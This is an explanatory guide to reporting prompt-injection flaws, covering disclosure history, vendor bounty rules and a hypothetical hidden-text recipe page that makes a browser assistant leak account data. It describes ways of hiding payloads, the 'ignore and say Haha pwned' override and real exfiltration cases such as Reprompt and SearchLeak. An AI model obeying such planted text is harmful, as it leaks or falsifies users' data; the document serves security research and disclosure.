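# Disclosing prompt-injection vulnerabilities and labelling hidden content in demonstrations

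## Prompt injection and the ordinary rules of vulnerability disclosure

Prompt injection is the use of text to make an AI system follow instructions that its user or operator did not give. The text may be in a web page, an email or a shared document, and a person looking at the same page may notice nothing odd. When security researchers find a vulnerable system, they build a demonstration, tell the company or project responsible (the vendor), and at some point tell the public. This process follows the customs of vulnerability disclosure, which researchers, vendors and emergency-response teams have developed since the late 1980s for flaws in ordinary software, but those customs only partly fit prompt injection.

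In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranked prompt injection as the top risk in applications built on language models for the third year in a row (Coker, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026). The ranking rests on practitioners' judgement. By recorded incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer clean attacks reach a public database. That may well be right, but an overrated risk would also produce a low count.

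### How text takes over a language model

A large language model breaks its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces an answer by repeatedly predicting a likely next token. Someone who builds an application on a model writes instructions for it in plain language, for instance to summarise whatever page the user has open. The application joins those instructions to the page and sends both to the model as one sequence. If the page contains a sentence phrased as an order, no separate channel records who wrote it.

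The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), by analogy with SQL injection. In the classic SQL injection attack, someone types a fragment of SQL, the language programs use to query databases, into a web form. The program inserts the fragment into a query without safeguards, and the database runs it. Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's values separately so that the database never treats a value as a command.

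David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. A database treats commands and values differently, so a developer can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token and makes no such distinction. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model may act on it as though the recruiter had written it.

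Vendors try to build the missing boundary by training models to rank the operator's instructions above anything in the material the models read, running detectors over incoming text, and marking outside material as data. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that has none. Research summarised by Willison gives some support to this view. When the researchers rewrote attack text to look less like the format a model expects in a given role, while keeping its meaning the same to a human reader, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. If a model relies partly on style to identify who is speaking, an outsider can pass for someone with authority by imitating the right style.

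David C prefers to treat the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its powers. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but a language model remains open to being tricked, so David C recommends that designers limit what it can do while it handles untrusted text.

### Who the victim is

People use "prompt injection" loosely, and asking who is harmed sorts out most of the confusion.

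In indirect prompt injection, the instructions reach the system through material it reads, and the victim is the user. She asks for something innocent, and the system does something else with her data or in her name. The damage can be much worse when the system is an agent, meaning it can take actions such as opening pages, sending messages or running code.

In direct prompt injection, the user types text that overrides the operator's instructions. This harms the operator, for example when a shop's customer-service bot offers a discount that the shop never authorised. A jailbreak also comes from the user, but it targets the model's own safeguards. The user gets the forbidden output they wanted, so any harm falls on third parties or on the vendor's reputation.

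Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking by the structure of the application instead of by who the victim is. In his wording, as quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack counts as prompt injection only if an application joins a trusted string of text to an untrusted one. Willison (2024) returned to the distinction because people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The two tests usually agree, but some cases are hard to classify. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* recounts an argument over an attack by the researcher Riley Goodside that used invisible text. Another participant, known as Pliny the Prompter, doubted that it was prompt injection. The same invisible characters could serve either purpose, since a user might paste them in knowingly to attempt a jailbreak or become a victim by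 unknowingly copying them from a web page.

Usage has not settled, and Coker's definition covers a legitimate user's input as well as an attacker's. Vendors' rules on which reports they accept often depend on the choice of word.

### How authors hide text from people

Hidden content is text that a machine reads but a person looking at the page or document does not see. This can happen because a browser displays a page for people to look at, while an AI system often receives the underlying text. Someone can hide text by matching its colour to the background, making it too small to notice, or placing it beyond the edge of the visible page or underneath a picture. Web pages may also contain comments, which are notes in the source code that browsers do not display. Documents and images carry metadata, such as a title, keywords or a description, in fields that few readers open. Unicode, the standard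 that gives every written character a number, also includes characters that are invisible in most programs.

Which of these methods works depends on how the assistant reads the page. An assistant that reads the source code may pick up a comment that one reading a screenshot will miss. Web designers routinely add hidden text for screen-reading software used by blind people, so hidden text is not in itself a sign of malice. It becomes an attack when it contains a payload, the part of the planted text that gives the AI system instructions. Hiding the payload keeps people from noticing it but does not make a model more likely to follow it, and visible text can work just as well.

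### What happens to an ordinary flaw

Suppose a researcher discovers that a photo viewer runs any code that someone has put in a malformed image when it opens the file. This flaw is a vulnerability as defined in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), which uses the term for a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. The guide comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated reports of such flaws since 1988. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

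The researcher writes to the vendor privately and encloses a proof of concept, a demonstration that the vulnerability is real. In this case it might be an image that makes the viewer launch the computer's calculator. If the vendor does not reply, or if several vendors share the flaw, she can bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The vendor's staff repeat her steps, confirm the flaw and rank it against the others they have yet to address. Meanwhile both sides keep the flaw private for an agreed period, called an embargo. Engineers write and test a patch, and the researcher may check that it works.

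The flaw then needs a shared name. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for one vulnerability, which scanners and security teams use to check whether they are affected. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains that the MITRE Corporation manages the system, authorises other organisations to issue identifiers within their own scope, and settles disputes. A record in the US National Vulnerability Database also includes a standard product name, a weakness category and a numerical severity score.

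The vendor then publishes an advisory, a public notice of who is affected and what to do. The researcher publishes her technical account at the same time or a little later, and the people who run the photo viewer may or may not install the patch. Security people use the term "coordinated disclosure" for reporting a flaw privately, allowing time for a fix and then publishing. Some vendors also pay outsiders for valid reports through a bug bounty programme, and some offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against research done within stated rules.

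The formal standard, ISO/IEC 29147:2018, gives vendors requirements and recommendations on receiving vulnerability reports and publishing remedies (ISO, 2018). A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the work between those two steps. ISO confirmed ISO/IEC 29147 in 2024 and now lists it for revision. It does not address the people who report vulnerabilities, and CERT/CC states that its own guide does not have the authority of a standard. How long a researcher should keep a vulnerability secret is therefore a matter of custom, which developed out of a long dispute.

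### The quarrel over secrecy

In the early 1990s, people who found a vulnerability usually reported it to CERT. The internet engineer Paul Vixie defended this practice in *Re: Pro Disclosure* (1994), although his description of it was unflattering. In his account, attackers find a hole and use it, somebody notices and tells CERT, and CERT tells the vendors. Some vendors produce a patch and others ignore the report. CERT then announces that the hole exists without saying how it works. *The Beginning Wasn't Full-Disclosure*, by flyingpenguin, traces Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993, to dissatisfaction with CERT's handling of disclosure.

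The case for full disclosure, or publishing everything, relies on rediscovery. According to an article published by USENIX (1999), if one person has found a problem, someone else probably has or will, so knowing about an unpatched flaw is better than being exposed to it unknowingly.

Microsoft's answer, *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001), came after a year of destructive computer worms. Culp, who ran the company's security response centre, blamed researchers who published step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws. He pointed out that the worms used the published techniques, in some cases down to identical code and file names. He argued that administrators need to know how to protect a system and don't need instructions for attacking it. His evidence is good, but it supports a narrower policy than secrecy. By his own account, vendors had released patches long before the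 worms appeared, in some cases as much as a year, and few users had installed them. A longer embargo would therefore not have helped, though withholding the working code might have.

Within weeks Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, accused Microsoft of leading an effort to restrict information about vulnerabilities, in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001). He gave the economic argument more fully in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007). He argued that a flaw costs a vendor's customers far more than it costs the vendor, so the vendor treats it as a public-relations problem and ignores private reports. Only publication, he argued, made vendors fix flaws. On this view coordinated disclosure, then commonly called "responsible disclosure", works because the vendor knows that the researcher can publish anyway.

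A deadline sets a date for carrying out that threat. In the best-known example, Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, gave vendors 90 days from the report and then published the details whether or not a patch existed. Project Zero (2019) says that its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors set the pace, during which many fixes took over six months and some never arrived. Figures added later to the same page show that by July 2025 the team had reported 2,131 vulnerabilities under the deadline and had disclosed 95 of them without a patch. The contrast with the earlier decade is hard to dismiss, though it does not prove that the deadline caused the faster fixes, since vendors were improving for other reasons too.

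Shorter deadlines are now replacing the 90-day norm. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November that Project Zero would publish 90 days after every report with almost no exceptions, dropping the extra 30 days it used to allow for users to install a patch. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. She writes that AI has made it more likely that an attacker finds the same bug, and that it lets attackers work back from a patch to the flaw almost at once. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published three days later, cuts the window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with those Anthropic reports to others from January 2027. Project Zero does not vary its deadline by severity, because severity does not affect whether an attacker will find the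 flaw.

ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes one critic, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects software maintainers to "burn out and give up". His objection is persuasive for volunteers who maintain free software, but less so for a large vendor with a security department.

### The first private report of prompt injection

Prompt injection entered the vulnerability disclosure system in 2022, as the company Preamble describes in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). On 3 May 2022, Preamble emailed OpenAI, the maker of the language model GPT-3, to report that injected text could subvert a version of the model while it was classifying text. OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, and Preamble sent further examples the next day. Preamble disclosed the vulnerability publicly on 22 September,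 142 days after the first email.

By then the vulnerability was already public, because Riley Goodside had posted his own demonstration on 11 September and Willison had written about it the next day. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a text from English into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore that request and output "Haha pwned!!", and GPT-3 did so. The phrase served as a marker, a harmless, distinctive string whose appearance in the output proves that the model followed the payload.

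Preamble began with the ordinary sequence, and its private report and the quick acknowledgement look just like those for a flaw in a photo viewer. But acknowledging an email does not confirm a vulnerability, and Preamble's timeline lists no patch, identifier or advisory. Preamble published its finding only after Goodside had publicly demonstrated the same weakness, within about four months of the private report, which supports the rediscovery argument of 1999. This is one case told from the reporter's side, so it cannot show what OpenAI thought of the report. It does show that the later steps, such as patching and issuing an advisory, had little to act on. Researchers still disagree on whether private reporting suits prompt injection at all.

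### An invented case: the recipe page

In a hypothetical case, a researcher is testing a browser assistant, an agent inside a web browser that can read the page on screen and open other pages. She posts a recipe for lentil soup on her own website and adds a few lines of text in the background colour, so that a reader sees only the recipe. She then signs in to a test account she created, opens the page and asks the assistant to summarise it.

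The assistant returns the ingredients and the method. It also opens a URL on a server she controls, and the URL contains a value from her test account. She finds the visit and the value in her server's log.

This is indirect prompt injection. In a real attack, the victim would be the user, who would get the summary she asked for and might see no sign that anything else had happened. An attacker who planted the same lines in a popular recipe could collect any data the assistant was able to read and send.

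The researcher's proof of concept is on the public web, so another company's assistant or a person looking for soup may land on it. Either would be a bystander, a person or AI system that encounters a demonstration without having agreed to take part. For people, at least, she could add a label, a notice saying that the page has hidden content, what instructions it contains, and who put it there.

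### Where the ordinary sequence strains

The researcher with the photo viewer had an easier job because her image will normally do the same thing each time someone opens it in the same version of the program. The recipe page works only on some attempts, because models commonly choose among likely tokens partly at random and small changes in wording also affect the outcome. NCC Group's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, a set of tests from 2022, found that some payloads aimed at a translation prompt worked only if they contained the word "translate". Without it, the model translated the payload into French. Results are therefore reported as rates. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025), which describes experiments from 2022, gives a success rate of 31% against undefended GPT-3 models, which are now long obsolete.

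An attack's reproduction rate is the share of repeated trials in which it works. Because this rate can be below 100%, a vendor's analyst who opens the recipe page once and gets an accurate summary has not refuted the report. Cattell and colleagues add that most vendors offer their models as online services whose version the user cannot see. A researcher who fails to repeat an attack may therefore not know whether she was unlucky or the vendor changed the model.

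Even a vendor who accepts the report may have no complete fix. Four days after naming prompt injection, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, "I have no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection!" According to Coker, OWASP's advice in 2026 is still to design the surrounding system on the assumption that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary. The maker of the browser assistant could stop it from opening addresses that contain account data. That would close the researcher's route, but the assistant might still obey hidden text in other ways. It would then be unclear whether the vulnerability was "fixed", yet the ordinary sequence uses the fix to decide when the embargo ends and what the advisory says. Project Zero has had a similar problem with conventional software. Silvanovich writes that agreeing with a vendor on whether a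 bug is fixed can take several rounds of messages, and the new policy no longer makes the publication date depend on the answer.

It can be just as hard to determine which company is responsible. CERT/CC once issued a notice about a weakness common to every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model to its data, and could not say which vendor should receive it. A payload that works on several companies' assistants raises a milder version of the problem. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that recipients of AI flaw reports do not by default pass them on to other affected companies, so the researcher has to notify each one herself. The forms in the twelve reporting systems it surveyed had between 7 and 53 fields.

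A prompt-injection payload is also written in ordinary language. Project Zero defends publishing proofs of concept by arguing that an attacker would almost always need substantial further work to turn one into a usable attack. Someone who copies the hidden lines from the recipe page may need only to change the address, though a different model may call for different wording. Filters offer limited protection because, as David C notes, an attacker can rephrase a blocked sentence in endless ways. The malformed image threatens only people who open it in the faulty viewer, whereas the hidden lines are instructions to any AI system that reads them, including one a vendor uses to sort incoming reports if the researcher has pasted the payload into her report.

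## Deciding whether a finding is a reportable vulnerability

The researcher with the recipe page knows that a browser assistant followed text she had hidden. Before writing to the vendor, she needs to work out whether its staff will treat this as a vulnerability. Vendors with written rules on this mostly ask what the injection lets an attacker do to someone else, so showing that the model obeyed the text is not enough.

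0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for generative AI, gives the plainest version of this test in its *Program Scope*. It asks whether the researcher can make an application read, write or execute whatever she chooses. It treats an attack that affects only the model's output as a jailbreak and puts it in a separate category.

### Why vendors look at the outcome

Vendors already know that planted text can steer their products. The Next Web article *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* cites an analysis of 78 studies in which every coding agent was vulnerable to prompt injection. Attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 85% of the time. Another demonstration that an agent followed planted instructions therefore tells the vendor little, but proof that the agent sent a customer's email to an attacker gives the vendor a specific harm to prevent.

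Google gave three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of its bounty in a 2024 post, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. Jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. Google's staff also cannot easily tell whether two jailbreaks are the same bug, which matters because Google pays whoever reports a bug first. Finally, there may be infinitely many jailbreaks, so stopping them all may be infeasible. The last two reasons apply equally to indirect prompt injection, since an attacker can reword hidden text as freely as a user can reword a jailbreak. Only the first reason separates the two, so the exclusion depends heavily on whether an attack harms someone other than the person who carries it out.

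Google's earlier rules for AI products, the *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, covered injections that the victim could not see and that changed the victim's account or assets. They also covered injections into tools whose output feeds decisions directly affecting users. Under the second rule, hidden text that made a recruiter's system approve an applicant could have counted, even though the attacker changed only the model's output.

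How the text arrives is a poor substitute for this test. In January 2026 Microsoft patched its Copilot assistant against an attack called Reprompt (iTnews, *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack*). The victim clicked a link that opened Copilot with a prompt already filled in, and Copilot then began sending personal data to the attacker's server. Judged by its route, this was direct injection, because the prompt arrived in the box where users type. But the attacker had written the prompt and the user lost the data, so a vendor that dismissed everything in that box would have missed the attack.

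### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for problems that may not meet its definition of a security vulnerability. It covers third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker's text reliably hijacks a victim's agent and makes it take a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time, so researchers need repeated trials to show it. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks.

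According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, OpenAI also requires a problem to have a clear remedy and does not reward requests for general product improvements. This condition is awkward for prompt injection, which nobody can fully fix. The recipe-page researcher would do better to propose a specific control, such as stopping the assistant from opening addresses that contain account data, than to ask for a model that ignores hidden text.

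The 50% threshold is also a poor measure of harm. If 10,000 people's agents read a planted page and the attack works one time in ten, a thousand people lose data. The threshold makes more sense as a way to limit the work of checking reports. Google's staff wrote in 2024 that an attack they fail to repeat may work only about once in a hundred tries.

In November 2026 OpenAI raised the payments in its separate security programme. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports a base payment of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, or up to $100,000 for an exceptional one. OpenAI also pays more for high-quality reports and says a reliable proof of concept helps its engineers isolate the bug. Its staff can move reports between the two programmes, so an injection that exposes a conventional security flaw may end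 up in the better-paid one.

### Google's rules

Google opened an AI reward programme in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. But OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists Google's own examples of qualifying bugs, and one is an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door. Another summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

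These two accounts are consistent if Google excludes prompt injection itself but pays for what an attacker achieves with it. Google wants users to report content issues, such as getting Gemini to produce a foolish answer, through the product's own feedback tools. It treats an outsider's use of hidden text to change a user's account as a vulnerability, and pays up to $20,000 for one in a flagship product such as Gemini or the AI features in Search. A flaw that allows theft of sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in flagship and standard products and up to $10,000 elsewhere.

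Google has since changed two related programmes. It stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed the reviewers (Markovic 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). In its general programme, it will automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, once it has fixed the bug and a waiting period has passed. Google's *Expanding Transparency*, which announces that change, also reports that duplicates are running at 15 times the 2023 level and that the average report is three times as long, which is a reason to keep a report short and well evidenced.

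### Microsoft's severity ratings

Microsoft defines prompt injection as the ability to inject instructions that produce unintended output with a specific security impact. It rates an injection Critical if the attacker can steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no user interaction, and Important if the attack needs some interaction, such as one or more clicks. An attacker who only influences the output has neither stolen data nor performed privileged actions. Microsoft assesses harmful or misleading content separately, as in or out of scope, without a severity rating.

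Microsoft's staff use these ratings as guidelines and also consider how easy an attack is to carry out. In June 2026 the company fixed a Copilot flaw called SearchLeak that needed a single click, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Помилка Microsoft змусила Copilot довіряти хакерам*. Under the written scheme, the need for a click suggests a rating of Important, but both RBC-Ukraine and Okemwa (2026), in *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*, called the flaw critical. A researcher can use the scheme to estimate how a vendor will rate her finding, but she should not treat her own rating as final.

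### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's current bounty policy dates from 7 May 2026, the day the company closed its older disclosure programme to new reports and directed researchers to the bounty (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic says the bounty covers vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code. The policy excludes issues with model content and responses, including jailbreaks, harmful output and hallucinations, and does not mention prompt injection.

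It is therefore unclear whether the recipe page is a reportable vulnerability. Opening an attacker's address is a model response, but if the product lets account data leave that way, its code lacks a safeguard. A researcher would be wise to describe the missing safeguard in her report. She would also need a working proof of concept, because Anthropic may close theoretical reports that come from automated scanners or AI.

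Anthropic's past conduct suggests that it will take a demonstrated data theft seriously. According to The Next Web, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all paid bounties for flaws in AI agents. In March 2026 the security firm Oasis described an attack that hid instructions in a link to Claude, Anthropic's assistant. The instructions could make Claude search the victim's past conversations and upload what it found to the attacker's account. The attack combined three flaws, and Anthropic fixed the injection first, according to TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai*.

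Root.cz's *ShadowPrompt* describes another case, in which any web page could silently send instructions to Claude's Chrome extension. Koi Security reported the problem through HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounty. The attack relied on an overly broad list of trusted addresses and a scripting flaw in another company's component. These are ordinary code flaws, so the case does not show how Anthropic would treat hidden text on a page that the user had asked Claude to read.

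Two other Anthropic policies are easy to confuse with this one. The *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is for universal jailbreaks, which reliably produce forbidden responses whatever the request. The new 30-day and 45-day disclosure deadlines do not generally apply to reports Anthropic receives, as Infosecurity Magazine explains in *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

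### What 264 vendors accept

These four companies have more developed rules than most. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) studied 264 AI vendors from nine of the market-research firm Gartner's product categories. They looked for disclosure policies in the contact files that websites publish for security researchers, on three bug bounty platforms and through web searches, then checked the companies' own sites. They found policies for 168 vendors. The other 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability.

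The researchers sorted each document into up to 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. They then searched for AI terms and found 48 vendors, or 18%, that mentioned AI risks. This gave them 422 passages to classify by theme. Two researchers independently classified the same random sample of 100, with strong agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The first author classified the rest. The researchers also used archived copies to trace 205 AI-related changes to the policies between 2018 and 2025.

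The vendors were most willing to accept a flaw when they defined it by what an attacker gains:

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, and 14 policies on prompt injection are too few for a precise industry-wide estimate. The pattern still matches the outcome test closely. Prompt injection falls in the middle, as expected, because the term describes a method without specifying the damage.

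Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact as a reason for excluding AI flaws, and seven regarded the behaviour as expected. Five cited results that nobody could reliably reproduce, four accepted a low risk, and two said they could not patch the problem. GitHub, for example, described one accepted risk as a trade-off between security and usability. These reasons cover AI flaws in general, but a vendor could give any of them in response to a prompt-injection report.

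Piao and colleagues also classed 46 of the vendors as proactive, meaning that they say how to report AI flaws, 115 as silent, and the remaining 103 as restrictive. Only seven of the restrictive vendors refuse AI reports outright. The other 96 are the vendors with no reporting channel, and many of them may be young companies that have not set one up. A vendor whose policy is silent on AI may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had no AI rules in its policy but had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

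The study's date for Asana's acceptance of prompt injection looks wrong. The researchers give March 2020 in one passage and June 2020 in another, but Willison did not coin the term until 2022. A later edit to an older page may explain the early date. The mistake does not affect the counts of current policies, but it weakens the study's claim that vendors acted early on this type of attack.

The policies have also changed since the study's data ended in August 2025. At that time OpenAI accepted reports of AI issues only through a separate, unpaid channel, saying they were not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Seven months later it was offering to pay for reports of third-party prompt injection.

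### Whether AI flaws need rules of their own

Some security specialists see no need for special rules for prompt injection. If an attacker steals customer data, the vendor has a vulnerability, and it hardly matters whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection. On this view, a vendor can add its AI products to its existing list of systems that researchers may test, and it can judge each report by its impact.

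There is reasonable evidence that this works. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes that published their rewards for AI flaws, and 20 of them used the same price scale as for other flaws. In the first year of its AI rewards, Google received more than 140 reports, and about one in six led its product teams to make a change, close to the rate across its other programmes. Piao and colleagues also cite the 82% of vendors with no AI-specific rules to suggest that most vendors take this view, but this evidence is much weaker because the 82% includes vendors with no disclosure policy.

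The case for separate rules starts from the fact that a flaw in a model may have no complete fix, even after a vendor accepts the report. Google similarly distinguishes a security vulnerability, which needs a fix, from an "abuse risk", which comes from a feature that people can misuse. For an abuse risk, the company often keeps the feature and adds protections around it. Piao and colleagues take statements like this to suggest that vendors are shipping products they admit they can never directly fix.

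Supporters of separate rules can also point to harms that an outcome test tends to leave out. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these vendors, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports of such problems. The 41% figure is probably too high, because the incident database relies heavily on press coverage. Even so, most of these harms involve neither an attacker nor stolen data, so a bounty for security flaws may be the wrong place to handle them.

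For prompt injection, the outcome test is the better way to decide whether a finding counts. It gives the researcher something definite to prove and does not depend on how people use the word "jailbreak". But it does not settle how often an attack must work, or when two reports describe the same flaw. Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with a single underlying cause. In ordinary software, that cause is often a particular piece of code. With prompt injection, one could argue that every case has the same cause, the model's failure to separate instructions from data, and that a vendor need pay only once. Anthropic presumably does not intend this, but a researcher cannot tell from the rule which findings share a cause. Vendors need specific rules for such questions, and OpenAI's 50% threshold is an early example.

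### Three versions of the recipe page

If the hidden text only changes the summary, so that the assistant leaves celery out of the soup, all four vendors would probably reject the researcher's report. OpenAI asks for a harmful action or a leak, Google treats false content as product feedback, and Anthropic excludes model responses. Microsoft reserves its two highest ratings for stolen data and privileged actions.

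A reader with a celery allergy could still be harmed. The vendor can fairly reply that the owner of a recipe page can leave out the celery without any hidden text. The injection gives the owner little power that she did not already have over her own page.

This reply fails when hidden text in one document alters information from another. Håkon Måløy found that white text in a Word file could make Copilot halve every financial figure in a report it was drafting from several files. Copilot also copied the hidden instructions into the new report, which had the same effect in a later drafting session. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026), Microsoft confirmed the behaviour and deployed two mitigations, but Måløy could still reproduce that class of attack when he published in July. The demonstration sent no data to an outsider,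 but it falsified figures that the attacker had no right to change and that a company might rely on. A researcher whose attack changes only the output should therefore find out whose information it changes and who will act on the result.

In a more serious version, the assistant puts a private value from the test account into a link below the recipe. If the user clicks the link, the value reaches the researcher's server. This leaks another person's data, which is an outcome that OpenAI and Google pay for, though OpenAI also requires the attack to work often enough. Its severity under Microsoft's scheme is Important. Requiring a click reduces the number of likely victims, and under its earlier rules Google considered such preconditions when estimating an attack's probability.

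Real leaks that begin with a link have received uneven treatment. In 2026, the security company Varonis reported three such leaks in Copilot. Reprompt received no CVE, press reports called SearchLeak critical, and Microsoft patched CoSnitch under CVE-2026-24301, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. The absence of a CVE is therefore not good evidence that a vendor thought a flaw unimportant.

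The original version, in which the assistant opens the researcher's address without a click, is the worst. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 5 December 2026) reports three similar methods of stealing data, collectively named ReLeak.

Microsoft would rate the recipe page Critical if it decided that opening the page and asking for a summary did not count as user interaction. It gives "zero click" as an example of no interaction but doesn't say whether an ordinary request to the assistant counts as interaction. The Hacker News does not consider Måløy's attack zero-click, because someone has to start a drafting or editing task in Copilot. By that reasoning, the recipe page would be rated Important. The researcher can avoid arguing over the label by listing exactly what the user did, including asking for the summary, and pointing out that none of it would look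 risky to the user.

### Reports that prove only obedience

Many weak reports show that a model followed a hidden instruction, but not that an attacker could obtain or change anything belonging to the user. For example, a researcher might hide an instruction to end the summary with the marker "purple lentil seven" and send the vendor a screenshot in which the phrase appears. This is a sensible first experiment because it is harmless, but under the written rules an analyst could correctly close the report as expected behaviour with no security impact.

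Vendors often reject reports that a model has revealed its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. Microsoft does not consider this a vulnerability. Under its earlier rules, Google accepted such reports only if the prompt contained sensitive information.

Even a visit to the researcher's server may not show that the browser assistant disclosed any data. Opening addresses is part of the assistant's job, and if her hidden text already contained the complete address, the assistant disclosed nothing by opening it. To test for disclosure, she can store a random value in the test account and leave it out of the recipe page. If that value then appears in her server's log, the assistant must have read it from the account and sent it out. That meets 0DIN's test and gives the vendor a specific data flow to block.

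The researcher also has to keep the attacker and the victim separate. If the attack works only when she pastes the hidden text into the assistant herself, the vendor may conclude that she has attacked her own session. In a convincing demonstration, the text is on a website the attacker controls, and the victim, signed in to a different account, makes an ordinary request. The researcher can play both roles, and OpenAI requires any victim account to be her own test account.

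A researcher's report should claim access only to what the assistant could reach during the test. If the test account had no mailbox connected, she has not shown that an attacker could read email, however likely that seems. She can say that the same route might expose email in other configurations, as long as she presents this as an inference. If she can only get the assistant to output the marker phrase, she can still tell the vendor through its feedback form or safety address, but she should not expect a bounty.

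## Checking what the law and the vendor's terms allow

The researcher should check that her test is legal before she opens the recipe page in the assistant, because reporting what she finds will mean describing how she found it. She had little to check with the photo viewer, since she ran it on her own computer and made the image herself. A browser assistant acts through an account on the vendor's service and opens pages that belong to other people, so a single test can need permission from several owners.

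A researcher could get into trouble under computer-misuse law or for breaking the vendor's terms of service, which often forbid adversarial testing. If she plants text on another company's site, that company's terms apply too. If a real person's data turns up in her server log, she may have a problem under privacy law.

### Computer-misuse law

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. On a strict reading, a researcher who ignores a vendor's ban on adversarial testing might lose her authorisation and so break this law. The Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a section of its manual for federal prosecutors dated 19 May 2022, rules out most such cases. Prosecutors may not charge someone with exceeding authorised access solely for breaking the terms of a web service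 that is open to the public. Using a made-up name for a test account should not lead to a charge on its own either.

Prosecutors should also decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and meant to do, good-faith security research. The Department defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harming individuals or the public. The researcher must also use what she learns primarily to make that kind of product, or the people who use it, safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify.

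The policy still allows charges against a person who has her own account on a service and gets into someone else's. The Department also considers a researcher unauthorised once she receives and understands an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter from the vendor, so she should stop testing that day.

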